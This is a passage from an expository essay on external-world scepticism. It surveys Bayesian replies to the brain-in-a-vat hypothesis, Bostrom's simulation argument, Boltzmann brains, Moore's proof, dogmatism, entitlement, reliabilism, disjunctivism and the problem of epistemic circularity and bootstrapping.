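The sceptic's obvious reply is to add that the scientists wanted you to have exactly the experiences you are having and knew how to produce them. This narrower hypothesis entails E, so your experience can't count against it.

Huemer replies that she has exchanged a low likelihood for a low prior. In the example, the vat hypothesis had a prior of 0.01 and one chance in ten thousand of producing your experience, so the narrower hypothesis that the scientists wanted you to have exactly this experience has a prior of only 0.000001. Your experience raises this to about 0.0000013, as the no-lowering result requires. The vat hypothesis as a whole became much less probable because your experience ruled out the versions in which the scientists show you something else. The version that remains is improbable only because it was improbable before you had any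 experience.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked Huemer why we couldn't "race the Real World theory against the Simulation-of-the-Real-World theory". Huemer replied online in 2021 that there is "no free lunch". Let B be the bare vat hypothesis, E your experience, and A an assumption that makes E certain when added to B. Adding A raises the likelihood from P(E | B) to 1 but multiplies the prior by P(A | B). If B is true, A can be true only if E is, so P(A | B) is no greater than P(E | B). The prior therefore falls by at least as large a factor as the likelihood rises, and by more if A includes details that your experience didn't require.

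One reader complained that the probabilities in this argument, including the likelihoods, were all made up. Huemer replies to a similar worry in his 2016 paper. He argues that if nobody can assess these probabilities, the sceptic can't say that our ordinary beliefs have little support, only that we don't know how much they have. This is a fair reply to a sceptic who claims to know that our beliefs are unjustified, but it gives us no reason to think that they are justified.

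### Is the ordinary world the better explanation?

A low prior probability for the deceiver hypothesis means little until we compare it with the prior of the ordinary world hypothesis. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel raised this objection in 2010 against Laurence BonJour, who had briefly defended an approach like Huemer's in 1985. Huemer says he has very little idea what the ordinary world hypothesis's prior is. But he sees no reason to give the bare vat hypothesis a much higher one, since the ordinary world hypothesis is no more complicated and is, if anything, more intuitive.

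Vogel argued in 1990 that the ordinary world explains our experience better than a deception would. He allowed the sceptic a well-organised deception, in which a computer has a file for every object we think exists, and the files affect one another as the objects would. This has the same structure as the ordinary explanation, but Vogel thought it would need extra rules. For example, no special law is needed to explain why two chairs cannot be in the same place at once, but the computer needs a rule to stop two files from containing the same location.

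It is less clear which hypothesis is simpler overall. Another reader of the exchange with Caplan argued that the vat hypothesis needs a whole world to support the laboratory, whereas the ordinary hypothesis needs only a world. Huemer rejects the vat hypothesis, but he pointed out that the ordinary hypothesis also needs giraffes and Mount Rushmore to exist, while the vat hypothesis needs only equipment that can produce experiences of them. The ordinary hypothesis seems to need fewer rules but more objects than the vat hypothesis, so we have to decide which kind of simplicity matters.

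We also need a reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Logic provides one only when one hypothesis includes the other, as "it is raining and windy" includes "it is raining" and so cannot be more probable. But the ordinary world and the vat are rival hypotheses, and neither includes the other. Scientists have done well by preferring simple theories, but a deceiver would have supplied our evidence of their success.

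The remaining possibility is that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors before any experience. Huemer argues that if we are justified in any judgements of probability, we must be justified in some of them independently of experience. Nobody directly observes a probability, and to infer one from observations we already need some idea of how strongly those observations support it. Huemer's argument doesn't show that a preference for simplicity is one of these independently justified judgements. But if it is, it could help to certify the belief that the world is ordinary, since it wouldn't depend on assuming that our senses are reliable.

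### When the deceiver has a motive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward an argument in 2003 that gives simulations a much higher probability on scientific grounds. He considered civilisations that become able to run detailed simulations of their own history, including the minds of the people in it. Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach this ability and choose to use it, and let N be the average number of such simulations that each of them runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the real history did, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is:

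f = pN / (pN + 1)

If one civilisation in a million runs these simulations, and each of those runs a billion, then pN is 1,000 and about 99.9 per cent of such people are simulated.

Bostrom did not conclude that we live in a simulation. He concluded that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run such simulations.
2. Almost none of those that could run many of them choose to do so.
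3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument assumed that a simulated brain would be conscious, and that without other evidence, your confidence that you are simulated should equal the fraction of people who are simulated. He thought people should divide their confidence roughly equally among three possibilities: almost no civilizations survive long enough to be able to simulate their ancestors, almost none of those that can do so choose to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

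The simulation argument weakens Huemer's case because programmers interested in their ancestors would have a reason to simulate a dull life in the early twenty-first century. Schneider adds that the usual reply to the sceptic, that knowledge doesn't require certainty, fails against a hypothesis that is more likely than not. She is right, but the simulation hypothesis meets that condition only if the argument's first two possibilities are improbable enough. And if Chalmers is right that simulated objects are real, we could keep most of our ordinary beliefs even if we discovered that we are simulated.

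It is odd to conclude from what we know about computers that we are in a simulation, because if we are, we have only ever examined simulated computers. But people who simulate their own past would presumably copy its physics fairly closely, so we could still learn something about their computers from ours. A physicist who concludes that she is a random fluctuation has no comparable reason to trust her evidence about physics.

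### Boltzmann brains

A *Boltzmann brain* is a brain that forms by chance out of randomly moving particles, complete with false memories, and usually falls apart almost at once. It is named after Ludwig Boltzmann, the physicist who explained why disorder tends to increase. Physicists measure disorder by *entropy*. A system has higher entropy when more microscopic arrangements of its matter would look the same from outside. According to the *second law of thermodynamics*, the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls, but it can fall by chance, and the probability of a fall of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS).

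In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) estimates that ΔS, the drop in entropy needed for a brain to form by random fluctuation, is about 10^66, so a brain is extremely unlikely to form at any particular time and place. But if the universe lasts long enough, brains will form anyway. Carroll considers a universe that lasts about e^(10^122) seconds, in which these Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber observers who evolved in the ordinary way. The leading cosmological model arguably predicts a future long enough for this, though Carroll thinks a better understanding of quantum physics may show that the brains would never form.

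The worry is that some of these brains would have exactly the experiences you are having now. Boltzmann suggested that our whole region of the universe might be a fluctuation. Richard Feynman pointed out that if the order around us were a fluctuation, we should find disorder whenever we looked somewhere new, which we don't. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025) also finds the suggestion unconvincing, partly because the entropy of the observable universe seems much lower than our existence requires.

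Carroll imagines a scientist who tries to settle the matter by testing Feynman's prediction. She looks again at the radiation left over from the Big Bang and finds it still there. But she faces the same problem Descartes had with dreams. In a universe full of fluctuations, most observers who remember checking a second ago are fluctuations too, and their memories of checking are false.

The physicist Don Page (2017) argues in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that conventional Bayesian reasoning is still enough to reject such a universe. As with Huemer's vat, one could say that nearly all the observers in such a universe would have jumbled experiences, so your orderly ones count against it. This treats you as a random pick from all observers, and Carroll borrows an example to show how strange that can be. Suppose there is an even chance that Jupiter is home to a trillion intelligent creatures.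 If it were, over 99 per cent of the observers in the solar system would live there. By the same reasoning, your being human makes it less than one per cent probable that they exist, even though nobody has checked Jupiter for them.

Carroll therefore compares you only with observers who have exactly your evidence. This avoids the silly conclusion about Jupiter, but in a universe full of fluctuations, nearly all of those observers are fluctuations.

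### Does a hypothesis that undermines itself have to be false?

If you are a Boltzmann brain, the physics you used to reach that conclusion got into your head by chance. You never read the papers, and nobody did the experiments. The hypothesis might be true, but you couldn't have good reason to believe it. Carroll calls such a hypothesis *cognitively unstable*, a term he takes from the philosopher of physics David Albert.

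He doesn't claim that this makes the hypothesis false. "We can't say for sure that it is not true," he writes, adding that no evidence could noticeably reduce its probability, since the evidence might have fluctuated into existence too. He proposes giving it a prior of zero, or close to it, because a cosmology that makes science impossible isn't worth taking seriously. This is sensible advice for a cosmologist choosing what to work on, but the reason is partly practical, and a useless hypothesis could still be true.

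Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, distinguish the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains from the argument for it. If we trust our records of past experiments, they support the known laws of physics, but they are also evidence that we have a real past and are not Boltzmann brains. If we don't, we have no reason to believe those laws, and so no reason to believe in Boltzmann brains either. The argument fails in both cases, but this doesn't show that the hypothesis is false.

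They also describe a stable version. Suppose the universe fluctuated into its most orderly state in the year 1000 and has been becoming more disordered ever since. All our scientific records date from after that, so they are reliable and we can trust the physics. But everything that seems older, such as Roman ruins, would be part of the fluctuation. This is like Russell's five-minute-old world, but with a thousand years of real history, and someone who believes it can consistently accept the physics behind it.

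Wolpert and his colleagues take no position on whether any of these hypotheses is true. They argue that data alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on which facts about entropy we assume. To reach the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, we assume only the universe's present entropy and work out its past and future entropy from that. The usual view instead assumes that entropy was very low at the Big Bang, which physicists call the *Past Hypothesis*. Each approach leaves out something we normally think we know. If we use both facts, the standard case for Boltzmann brains fails, but then we are already trusting what astronomers tell us about the Big Bang.

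One can also doubt that the reasoning is unstable. *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025) uses a simple probability model of a case of unreliable vision to argue that the instability in that case is an illusion, and suggests that the same holds for Boltzmann brains. Suppose you take a pill and then read on the bottle that it makes people misread labels. If you believe the label, you can't trust your reading of it, so you seem to lose your reason to believe it.

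But suppose you know that half the pills in the cupboard cause misreading, and that anyone who takes a bad pill sees one of ten messages at random, including this warning. One in a hundred bottles of harmless pills has the warning by mistake. You would have a 0.1 chance of seeing the warning after a bad pill and a 0.01 chance after a harmless one. Seeing it makes the odds 10 to 1 that you took a bad pill, and thinking about it further doesn't change them. You don't have to trust the label, because seeing the warning is evidence in the same way that a rash would be. So a person can sometimes have good evidence that her evidence is unreliable, if she has some other way of knowing how probable that evidence would be in each case. Someone who suspects that she is a Boltzmann brain may no longer have such knowledge.

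### From counting brains to expecting the next minute

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025), in *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, argue that evidence for a vast number of Boltzmann brains that duplicate yours is not evidence that you are one. In another paper, Dogramaci appeals to the principle that we should use all our evidence. Most birds can fly, but if you know that a particular bird is a penguin, you shouldn't conclude that it probably can. Likewise, he thinks we know something more about our own experiences, so we shouldn't conclude that they probably belong to a Boltzmann brain just because most experiences like them do. Whether he is right seems to depend on what counts as evidence. If evidence is only how things seem, your duplicates have all of it too, but if it includes facts about the world, as Leite holds, you may have evidence that they lack.

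The physicist Markus Müller would replace the counting with the question of what you will experience next. McQueen and Müller (2026) set out this view, and their disagreement about it, in *Realism about the external world*. Müller thinks it is a mistake to ask whether you are an ordinary person or a Boltzmann brain. On his view, you are a pattern of information that both contain, and you are no more identical to either than the number five is to the fingers on your left hand. If you are about to have the experiences of a Boltzmann brain, your surroundings will dissolve into radiation; otherwise, life will go on as usual.

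Müller uses a mathematical form of the preference for simplicity, which gives more probability to continuations of your experience that a shorter computer program could produce. A world whose laws and history take K binary digits to program gets a weight of at least about 2^(−K), so ten extra digits reduce that minimum by a factor of about a thousand. Life going on as usual takes a much shorter program than everything suddenly dissolving, so you should expect life to go on, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

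McQueen, a philosopher, objects that it isn't clear who has these experiences. If a self is something that moves from one pattern to the next, your sister's self might move into a Boltzmann brain's experiences while you kept talking to her body, which would no longer have a self. There would also be a definite number of selves, and Müller's answer works only if there isn't. If a self is only a bundle of connected patterns, McQueen thinks connecting them requires a physical world, and Müller denies that there is one at the most basic level.

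You can accept the preference for simplicity without accepting Müller's picture of reality. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that without some such preference, we would have to conclude that we were probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contained none. If every way your experience could continue were equally probable, you should expect the next second to be static, like Huemer's random pixels. To expect anything else, you have to favour some continuations before you see them.

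This makes a preference for order seem necessary for learning from experience, but it doesn't show that the preference leads to the truth. In Müller's theory it does, because he makes the preference a basic law of nature. The preference also won't help much against a skilled deceiver. A Boltzmann brain should expect its world to become disordered, so expecting the next minute to be normal means expecting not to have a Boltzmann brain's experiences. But a brain in a well-run vat should expect a normal minute too.

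## Is it reasonable to trust the senses without first ruling deception out?

Huemer and Vogel looked for a reason independent of the senses to reject the vat hypothesis. Other philosophers think you can reasonably believe there is a tree outside because you see it, even if you have done nothing to rule out a deceiver. The modern debate starts from a lecture by the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who claimed to prove that there is an external world by showing his audience his hands.

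### Moore's hands

Moore (1939), in *Proof of an External World*, gestured with one hand and said "Here is one hand", then with the other and said "and here is another". Hands are external objects, so he concluded that external objects exist. He required three things of a proof: its premise must differ from its conclusion, the speaker must know the premise, and the conclusion must follow. He thought his own proof met all three conditions, and compared it to settling a dispute about whether a page contains three misprints by pointing to each one.

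Moore admitted that he could not prove his premise that here was a hand. Someone who suspected that one of his hands was artificial could come up and feel it, but to give a general proof, Moore would have to prove that he was not dreaming. He said he had conclusive evidence that he was awake, but he could not say what all of it was. He denied that this spoiled his proof, because he held that people can know things they cannot prove.

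Ludwig Wittgenstein apparently thought the lecture was among Moore's best work. Wright (2002), in *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle*, doubts that many modern readers would agree, but it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with the proof. The argument is valid, and most people would grant the premise. A sceptic wouldn't, but someone can always reject an argument's premise.

Wright's diagnosis is easiest to see in another case. Suppose you watch a man mark a ballot paper and drop it in a box. You conclude that he has voted, and therefore that an election is taking place. But unless you already have reason to think this is a real election and not a rehearsal, what you saw gives you no reason to think he has voted. So if you were wondering whether the election was real, you couldn't settle it by reasoning from his vote.

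Wright thinks Moore's proof has the same fault. Moore's experience supports "here is a hand" only if he already has some warrant for thinking that a material world exists. (*Warrant* is Wright's word for whatever makes it rational to accept something.) The support for the premise therefore does not pass to the conclusion, which philosophers call *transmission failure*.

You can accept this diagnosis and keep closure. Wright (2012) explains in *Warrant transmission and entitlement* that closure doesn't specify how anyone acquires a warrant. At the polling station, you have warrant for believing that the man voted only if you also have warrant for believing that there is an election, as closure requires. But you needed the warrant about the election before you could get the one about the vote.

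If your experience supports beliefs about hands only when you already have warrant for believing in a material world, that warrant can't come from experience. To avoid scepticism, you could look for another source of warrant or deny that you need it in advance.

### Letting appearances count

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, denies that you must rule out deception before trusting your senses, a view he calls *dogmatism*. On this view, when you have an experience of a hand in front of you, the experience itself gives you justification for believing that there is a hand there, and this justification does not rest on your justification for believing anything else.

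Pryor calls this kind of justification *immediate*, and contrasts it with the kind you get from a car's fuel gauge. If the needle points to "E", you have justification for believing that you are out of petrol, but it rests partly on what you know about gauges. If you see a light ahead, you don't need any such background knowledge to be justified in believing there is one, and you don't need to be able to defend your belief. Pryor quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a small child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it against criticism.

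Evidence of deception can still defeat immediate justification. Pryor imagines a ticker tape running across the bottom of your visual field with the message "You are a brain in a vat". After seeing it, you would need independent grounds for rejecting that hypothesis before you could keep trusting your eyes. But a philosopher's description of a vat gives you no evidence that you are in one.

Like Leite, Pryor thinks the sceptic's argument assumes that you must first rule out deception, or in Pryor's terms, that you need *antecedent* justification for rejecting it. If dogmatism is true, you don't need this justification. Pryor wants to show non-sceptics how to keep their ordinary view of perception, and he argues that they should keep it until someone finds a good objection. He doesn't claim to refute the sceptic using only premises she would accept. He thinks Moore's proof gives its conclusion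 some justification, and that it seems feeble only because it can't persuade anyone who already doubts the conclusion.

White's *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006) raised what many considered a good objection. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* retells one of White's examples. While you are asleep, someone draws one of three cards at random and carries out the instruction on it. The three instructions are to leave your hands alone, to replace them with perfect fakes, and to cut them off and leave the stumps. You know all this when you wake up, raise an arm, and see what looks like a hand.

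Before you looked, the chance that you had a real hand was 1/3, and the chance that you did not have a fake one was 2/3. Looking rules out the stump, so both chances are now 1/2. Looking has made both a real hand and a fake more probable. This illustrates the earlier result that evidence can't count against a hypothesis that predicts it. Because a real hand is not a fake, you can never be more confident that you have a hand than that you don't have a fake. So to end up 95 per cent confident that you have a hand, you must have been at least 95 per cent confident beforehand that you didn't have a fake. That looks much like the antecedent justification Pryor said you could do without.

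Nico Silins replied that even if you need this prior confidence, your justification may not rest on it. For example, whenever you are justified in believing that you see a hand, you are also justified in believing that you exist, but your existence isn't your reason for believing in the hand. Moretti finds this unconvincing. In White's case, your confidence in the hand can't exceed your earlier confidence that it isn't a fake, and the obvious explanation is that the first depends on the second.

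Moretti prefers to reply that White used the wrong evidence. White's calculation starts from the belief "it appears to me that this is a hand", which you would expect to have if the hand were a fake. For a dogmatist, the evidence is the experience itself, and its content, that this is a hand, is incompatible with the hand being a fake. Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, turns this into a rule for changing probabilities. The experience should directly raise your confidence that you have hands, and your other probabilities should then adjust to fit.

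Suppose you start with a probability of 0.9 for a real hand, 0.05 for a fake and 0.05 for a stump. On White's method, the probability that you don't have a fake falls slightly when you seem to see a hand, from 0.95 to about 0.947. On Miller's method, the experience might raise the probability of a real hand to 0.98. The fake and the stump then split the remaining 0.02 equally, so the probability that you don't have a fake rises to 0.99.

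Miller's proposal shows that a dogmatist can obey the rules of probability. But it doesn't follow from those rules that the experience should raise the probability to 0.98, and the sceptic is asking whether it should. Moretti concedes White's point that noticing you are having the experience, rather than simply having it, should make you less confident that the hand isn't a fake. Anyone thinking about scepticism has noticed, so the extra support seems to be available mainly to people who aren't worried about it. Moretti adds that if people can assign probabilities in advance by appealing to virtues such as simplicity, dogmatism probably does nothing to defeat the sceptic.

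### Trust without evidence

Wittgenstein wrote *On Certainty*, his last notes, partly in response to Moore. He thought Moore had picked out a special kind of proposition but was wrong to say that he *knew* them. He compared these propositions to hinges, which have to stay put for a door to turn. For example, a historian checking the date of a treaty takes for granted that the earth existed before she was born. If she gave up that belief, no document could be evidence for any date, so it would be odd to call it one of her findings.

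Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?*, takes his epigraph from these notes: "My life consists in my being content to accept many things." He calls a proposition a *cornerstone* for a subject if you could not rationally claim warrant for any belief about that subject without having warrant for the proposition itself. The proposition that there is a material world is a cornerstone for beliefs about hands. Wright concedes to the sceptic that we have no evidence for cornerstones, but argues that we are *entitled* to accept them anyway. In *On epistemic entitlement II* (2014), he describes this acceptance as a kind of trust that doesn't come from evidence or from any achievement such as seeing or remembering. This fills the gap in his diagnosis of Moore, since you can trust that there is a material world before you look at your hands.

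An astrologer might claim the same entitlement to trust the stars. A defender of entitlement can reply that we can check horoscopes against what happens to people, and that we have good reason to think they fail. Nobody can check the senses as a whole without using them, and nobody has found a reason to reject them. This reply fairly excludes astrology, but it wouldn't exclude every eccentric cornerstone, since people could protect almost any doctrine by making it impossible to check.

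Duncan Pritchard develops Wittgenstein's idea differently. On his view, our commitment to not being radically mistaken isn't a belief that can count as knowledge, because we didn't acquire it for reasons and wouldn't give it up for reasons. Closure applies only to beliefs that someone could reach by deduction, so it doesn't apply to this commitment. He concludes that you can know you have hands without knowing that you are not a brain in a vat. His account explains why nobody has evidence for the commitment, but the commitment could still be false even if we can't give it up.

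Wright's entitlement raises a similar worry. One of his models is Hans Reichenbach's defence of predicting the future from the past. Reichenbach argued that if any method of prediction works, this one will, so we lose nothing by using it. Imagine someone trapped in a cave with only one passage. She has every reason to crawl along it, because otherwise she will starve. But this gives her no reason to believe that it leads out, and she would be wrong to conclude that it probably does. Likewise, people may have excellent reasons to trust their senses, since they could hardly live otherwise, without having any reason to think that their senses are accurate.

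*Problems for Wright's entitlement theory* (2021) contains a related objection, which Wright himself had named *leaching*. If you have only taken it on trust that there is a material world, that lack of evidence may spread to every belief that depends on it, as Wright puts it, like "rising damp". By looking, for example, you may have learned only that if there is a material world, there is a hand in front of you. In *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, Moretti and Wright (2022) discuss Wright's reply. He admits that accepting cornerstones is risky as far as the evidence goes, but maintains that we can still rationally claim the ordinary knowledge that depends on them.

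The opposite danger is *alchemy*, the subject of *On Epistemic Alchemy*. Suppose leaching doesn't happen, and looking at your hand gives you real justification for believing that it is there. If there is a hand, there is a material world, so you seem to gain real justification for believing in a material world too, although you began with only trust. Wright needs to stop the lack of evidence for cornerstones from undermining ordinary beliefs, without letting the justification for ordinary beliefs transfer to the cornerstones, and it is hard to see how he can do both. Even if he can, a BIV would be entitled to exactly the same trust.

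### Reliability and the deceived twin

In 1979 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Seeing something close up in good light is such a process, but wishful thinking is not. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable, which fits the fact that toddlers and dogs seem to know things without having a theory of perception. On this view, whether we know something becomes an empirical question about how well our faculties work (Mattey, 2015, *Contemporary Epistemology VI*). So if you have good eyes and live in an ordinary world, you are justified in believing what you see, even if you have never thought about brains in vats.

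White's argument may also threaten reliabilists who think you can learn from how things look without any prior reason to trust your eyes, as Jehle and Weatherson (2012) observe in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*. But the best-known objection to reliabilism, the *new evil demon problem*, comes from a 1983 paper by Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen. Imagine a twin who has had exactly the same experiences as you, all supplied by a demon. You both seem to see rain on the window, look again to make sure, and decide to take an umbrella. Your twin's perception almost never leads to true beliefs, so according to reliabilism he is not justified in believing that it is raining. Yet he seems just as reasonable as you. He looked carefully, and it is hard to think of anything he should have done differently.

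Pryor shares this intuition. He thinks someone deceived by a demon can be justified in believing that no demon is deceiving him, and that experience would justify beliefs however unreliable it was. Laurence BonJour described the reverse case, a man called Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. Norman comes to believe, through clairvoyance alone, that the President is in New York. He is right, but most people think he isn't justified in believing it.

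Goldman tried several answers to the demon problem. In 1986 he suggested that a process should count as reliable if it would produce mostly true beliefs in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Your twin's perception passes this test, so his beliefs are justified. In 1988 Goldman distinguished *strong* justification, which requires a reliable process, from *weak* justification, which requires only that the believer isn't at fault. You have both, and your twin has only the weak kind.

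Each answer gives up something we might want from justification. If your twin is justified, then nearly all of a person's beliefs about the world can be both justified and false. If he isn't, justification is a better guide to the truth, but nobody can find out by reflection whether they have it. Goldman's two kinds of justification describe this trade-off well but don't remove it.

### Evidence that the deceived do not have

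According to the parity premise, your evidence favours neither an ordinary world nor a vat. Much of the premise's appeal comes from the idea that you and a BIV have the same evidence. John McDowell rejects this idea because of his view of experience.

McDowell defends *disjunctivism*, the view that when you seem to see a hand, you are either seeing that there is a hand or in a state that only seems like that. Many philosophers have instead assumed that seeing a hand and hallucinating one involve the same inner experience, and that seeing merely adds the right cause. On McDowell's view, the two may have nothing important in common. Wright (2008), in *Comment on John McDowell's*, points out that you might mistake a waxwork for a living person, but it doesn't follow that living people are partly made of wax.

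If McDowell is right, when you see a hand, your reason for believing it is there is that you *see* that it is, and you couldn't see that if it weren't there. Ranalli's *Meta-epistemological Scepticism* (2015) contrasts this view, called disjunctivism, with Pryor's dogmatism, on which experience supports a belief without guaranteeing that it is true. Disjunctivists think that in good cases your evidence does guarantee that the belief is true, and that you can tell by reflection that you have this evidence. Reliabilism doesn't give you a reason of this kind.

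The obvious objection to disjunctivism is that you still can't tell whether you are seeing a hand or only seeming to. Wright doubted for this sort of reason that disjunctivism helps against the sceptic, who can grant that seeing is nothing like hallucinating and then ask what entitles you to think that you are seeing. Pritchard once had similar doubts but later defended McDowell's approach. Schönbaumsfeld reports in *True, but Inexpressible?* that Pritchard came to think an acceptable version of it would be the "holy grail of epistemology". Pritchard argues that you can have reason to favour one possibility over another even if you couldn't tell them apart by looking. Background evidence that Dretske's zebras aren't painted mules is a reason of this kind, but the vat scenario puts all such evidence in doubt.

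Timothy Williamson rejects parity in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) by equating a person's evidence with everything she knows. If you know that you have hands, that fact is part of your evidence, and it rules out your being a handless BIV. A BIV doesn't know that it has hands, so it has less evidence than you do. The drawback, as with Leite's appeal to facts about the world, is that people can be wrong about what evidence they have.

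Williamson answers that nobody can always tell what evidence they have, even if evidence is only how things seem. His example is someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very gradually, and feels hot by noon. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. Knowledge needs a margin for error, so if she knows that she feels cold at one moment, she must still feel cold a thousandth of a second later, since she couldn't notice so small a change. By assumption, she then knows that she feels cold at that later moment too, so she must still feel cold a thousandth of a second after that. Repeating this step often enough leads to the absurd result that she feels cold at noon. So at some moment that morning, she must feel cold without knowing it.

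If Williamson's argument works, it removes the main advantage of treating evidence as how things seem, which was that people could always know what evidence they had. But the woman in the example is only slightly wrong, and about a borderline case, while a BIV is wrong about nearly all the evidence it thinks it has about its surroundings. One can accept Williamson's argument and still be uneasy about an error that large.

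He could also use Leite's comparison with the drunk man to argue that only the BIV cannot discover its situation. This is consistent, but a BIV who had read Williamson would argue the same way.

### Stroud's complaint

Barry Stroud argued that answers of this kind leave us dissatisfied even if they are true. His main target was *externalism*, the view that whether you know something can depend on facts that you cannot establish by reflection. Reliabilism is the standard example. Suppose a reliabilist wonders whether she knows anything about the world. According to her theory, if her senses are reliable, she knows a great deal. To conclude that she does know these things, she needs to find out whether her senses are reliable, and she would have to use them to do it. If she does, and they are reliable, she may well come to know that she knows. But she wanted to understand how anyone could know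 about the world at all, and her explanation relies on some of the knowledge she set out to explain.

Ranalli presents this as a dilemma. We might demand that our knowledge of the world come from something we can know without already knowing anything about the world, such as how things seem to us. Stroud thinks this demand leads to scepticism. Or we might give up the demand, but then we can explain our knowledge of the world only by relying on some of it, which won't satisfy anyone who began by wondering whether we had any. Moore had noticed a similar problem. He thought he could show that people know things they can't prove, but only by using premises that nobody could know without already knowing that external things exist.

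Ernest Sosa replied on behalf of the externalist that no stronger answer is possible. Nobody could explain *all* their knowledge of the world without using some of it, however good their faculties were. Even a being whose senses never failed would have to rely on something to explain why it should trust them. We don't usually fault a theory for lacking an explanation that no theory could give.

This seems a good defence of the externalist against the charge of leaving something out. Ranalli doesn't think it removes Stroud's dissatisfaction, and it isn't necessarily irrational to want something you know is impossible. But Stroud is dissatisfied with our explanations, and Ranalli argues that accepting this dissatisfaction doesn't commit anyone to scepticism about the world. Someone could agree with Stroud that no satisfying account of our knowledge is possible and still know that it is raining.

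## Can a source of information show that it is itself reliable?

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it would be ridiculous to test a man's honesty by asking him whether he was honest, since he would say yes either way. Stroud's reliabilist seems to be in a similar position when she uses her senses to find out whether they are reliable. But people check their senses by looking again or touching something, and these checks don't seem as useless as Reid's question.

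### Using perception to test perception

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considered how someone might argue that perception is reliable. By "reliable" he meant that it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations people normally face, so it could be reliable even if it would fail in a world run by a demon. The simplest way to argue for this would be to check a large sample of perceptual beliefs and report that, say, 97 per cent of them were true. One might be your belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To check it, somebody has to look out of the window, which also relies on perception. A photograph wouldn't help, because somebody would have to look at it. Nor would an ecological theory that could predict where every goldfinch would be, because scientists would have had to develop it from observations.

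A less direct argument for the reliability of the senses is that people who rely on them can predict and control events, and that different observers usually agree, which would be surprising if their senses were misleading them. But we need our senses to check this evidence, since we find out whether a prediction came true by looking and whether other people agree with us by listening to them.

Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*, or relying on a source to show that the same source is reliable. In *logical* circularity, the conclusion is itself one of the premises. A list of true beliefs about goldfinches doesn't include the claim that perception is reliable, so using the list to support that claim isn't logically circular. But a person who accepts the list is already treating perception as reliable, even if she has never put this into words. A creature that detected goldfinches in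 another way could use the same premises without circularity.

He calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability would need premises from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

Alston thinks an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch justifies you in believing that one is there, and that you don't first need justification for believing that perception is reliable. Reliabilism and Pryor's dogmatism both allow this. You can then infer from justified premises that perception is reliable. You relied on perception to get the premises, but you can rely on something without yet being justified in believing that it is reliable. The argument could never persuade someone who really distrusted her senses, but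 it could give a reason for trusting them to someone who had always relied on them and had begun to wonder whether she should.

Alston rejects the claim that seeing the goldfinch justifies nothing unless you are also justified in believing that sight is reliable, because he thinks this demand has no natural stopping point. If seeing isn't enough without that further belief, it is unclear why seeing plus the belief would be enough without another belief that the combination is reliable. He argues that some condition must eventually be sufficient by itself, and he sees no reason why it shouldn't be seeing alone.

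### A driver and her petrol gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a case that makes this position look too generous. Roxanne's car has a very reliable petrol gauge. She believes whatever it shows, although she has no evidence that it is reliable. One day she looks at the gauge and believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. From these beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. The next day it reads "half", and she concludes in the same way that it was right again. After many days she has a long record of correct readings and no incorrect ones, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

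A simple reliabilist has to approve of every step, because Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge, her deductions and her generalisation from many cases are all reliable. On this view, she comes to know that the gauge is reliable without checking it against anything else. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and most agree that she can't learn about her gauge this way, though they disagree about where she goes wrong.

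Vogel concluded that reliabilism is false because it permits bootstrapping. If he is right, the natural place to block Roxanne's reasoning is her belief that the tank is full. She has no reason to trust the gauge, so she doesn't know the tank is full, even if the gauge is reliable. Without that knowledge, she can't record the gauge's reading as a success.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that it is reliable. All such theories make it too easy to know that a source is reliable. In a later paper, Cohen applies the argument to dogmatism. Dogmatists can agree that Roxanne needs background knowledge about gauges, but they can't say that we need it about our eyes. Suppose you look at a series of coloured cards. One looks red, so you believe that it is red. You also know by introspection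 that it looks red to you, so you conclude that your colour vision was right about this card. After repeating this with enough cards, you could conclude that your colour vision is reliable without ever having it tested.

Cohen's diagnosis is that a source can give you knowledge only if you know that it is reliable. This also stops Roxanne at her belief about the tank, but it doesn't specify which knowledge must come first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains the loophole this leaves. Some philosophers think that beliefs become knowledge together, once they fit one another well enough. On their view, Roxanne could come to know both that the tank was full and that the gauge is reliable when she completed her record. James Van Cleve pointed out that she would be following exactly the same steps as before, so her knowledge would be just as easy to get. To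 close the loophole, Cohen's principle would have to require her to know *beforehand* that the gauge is reliable.

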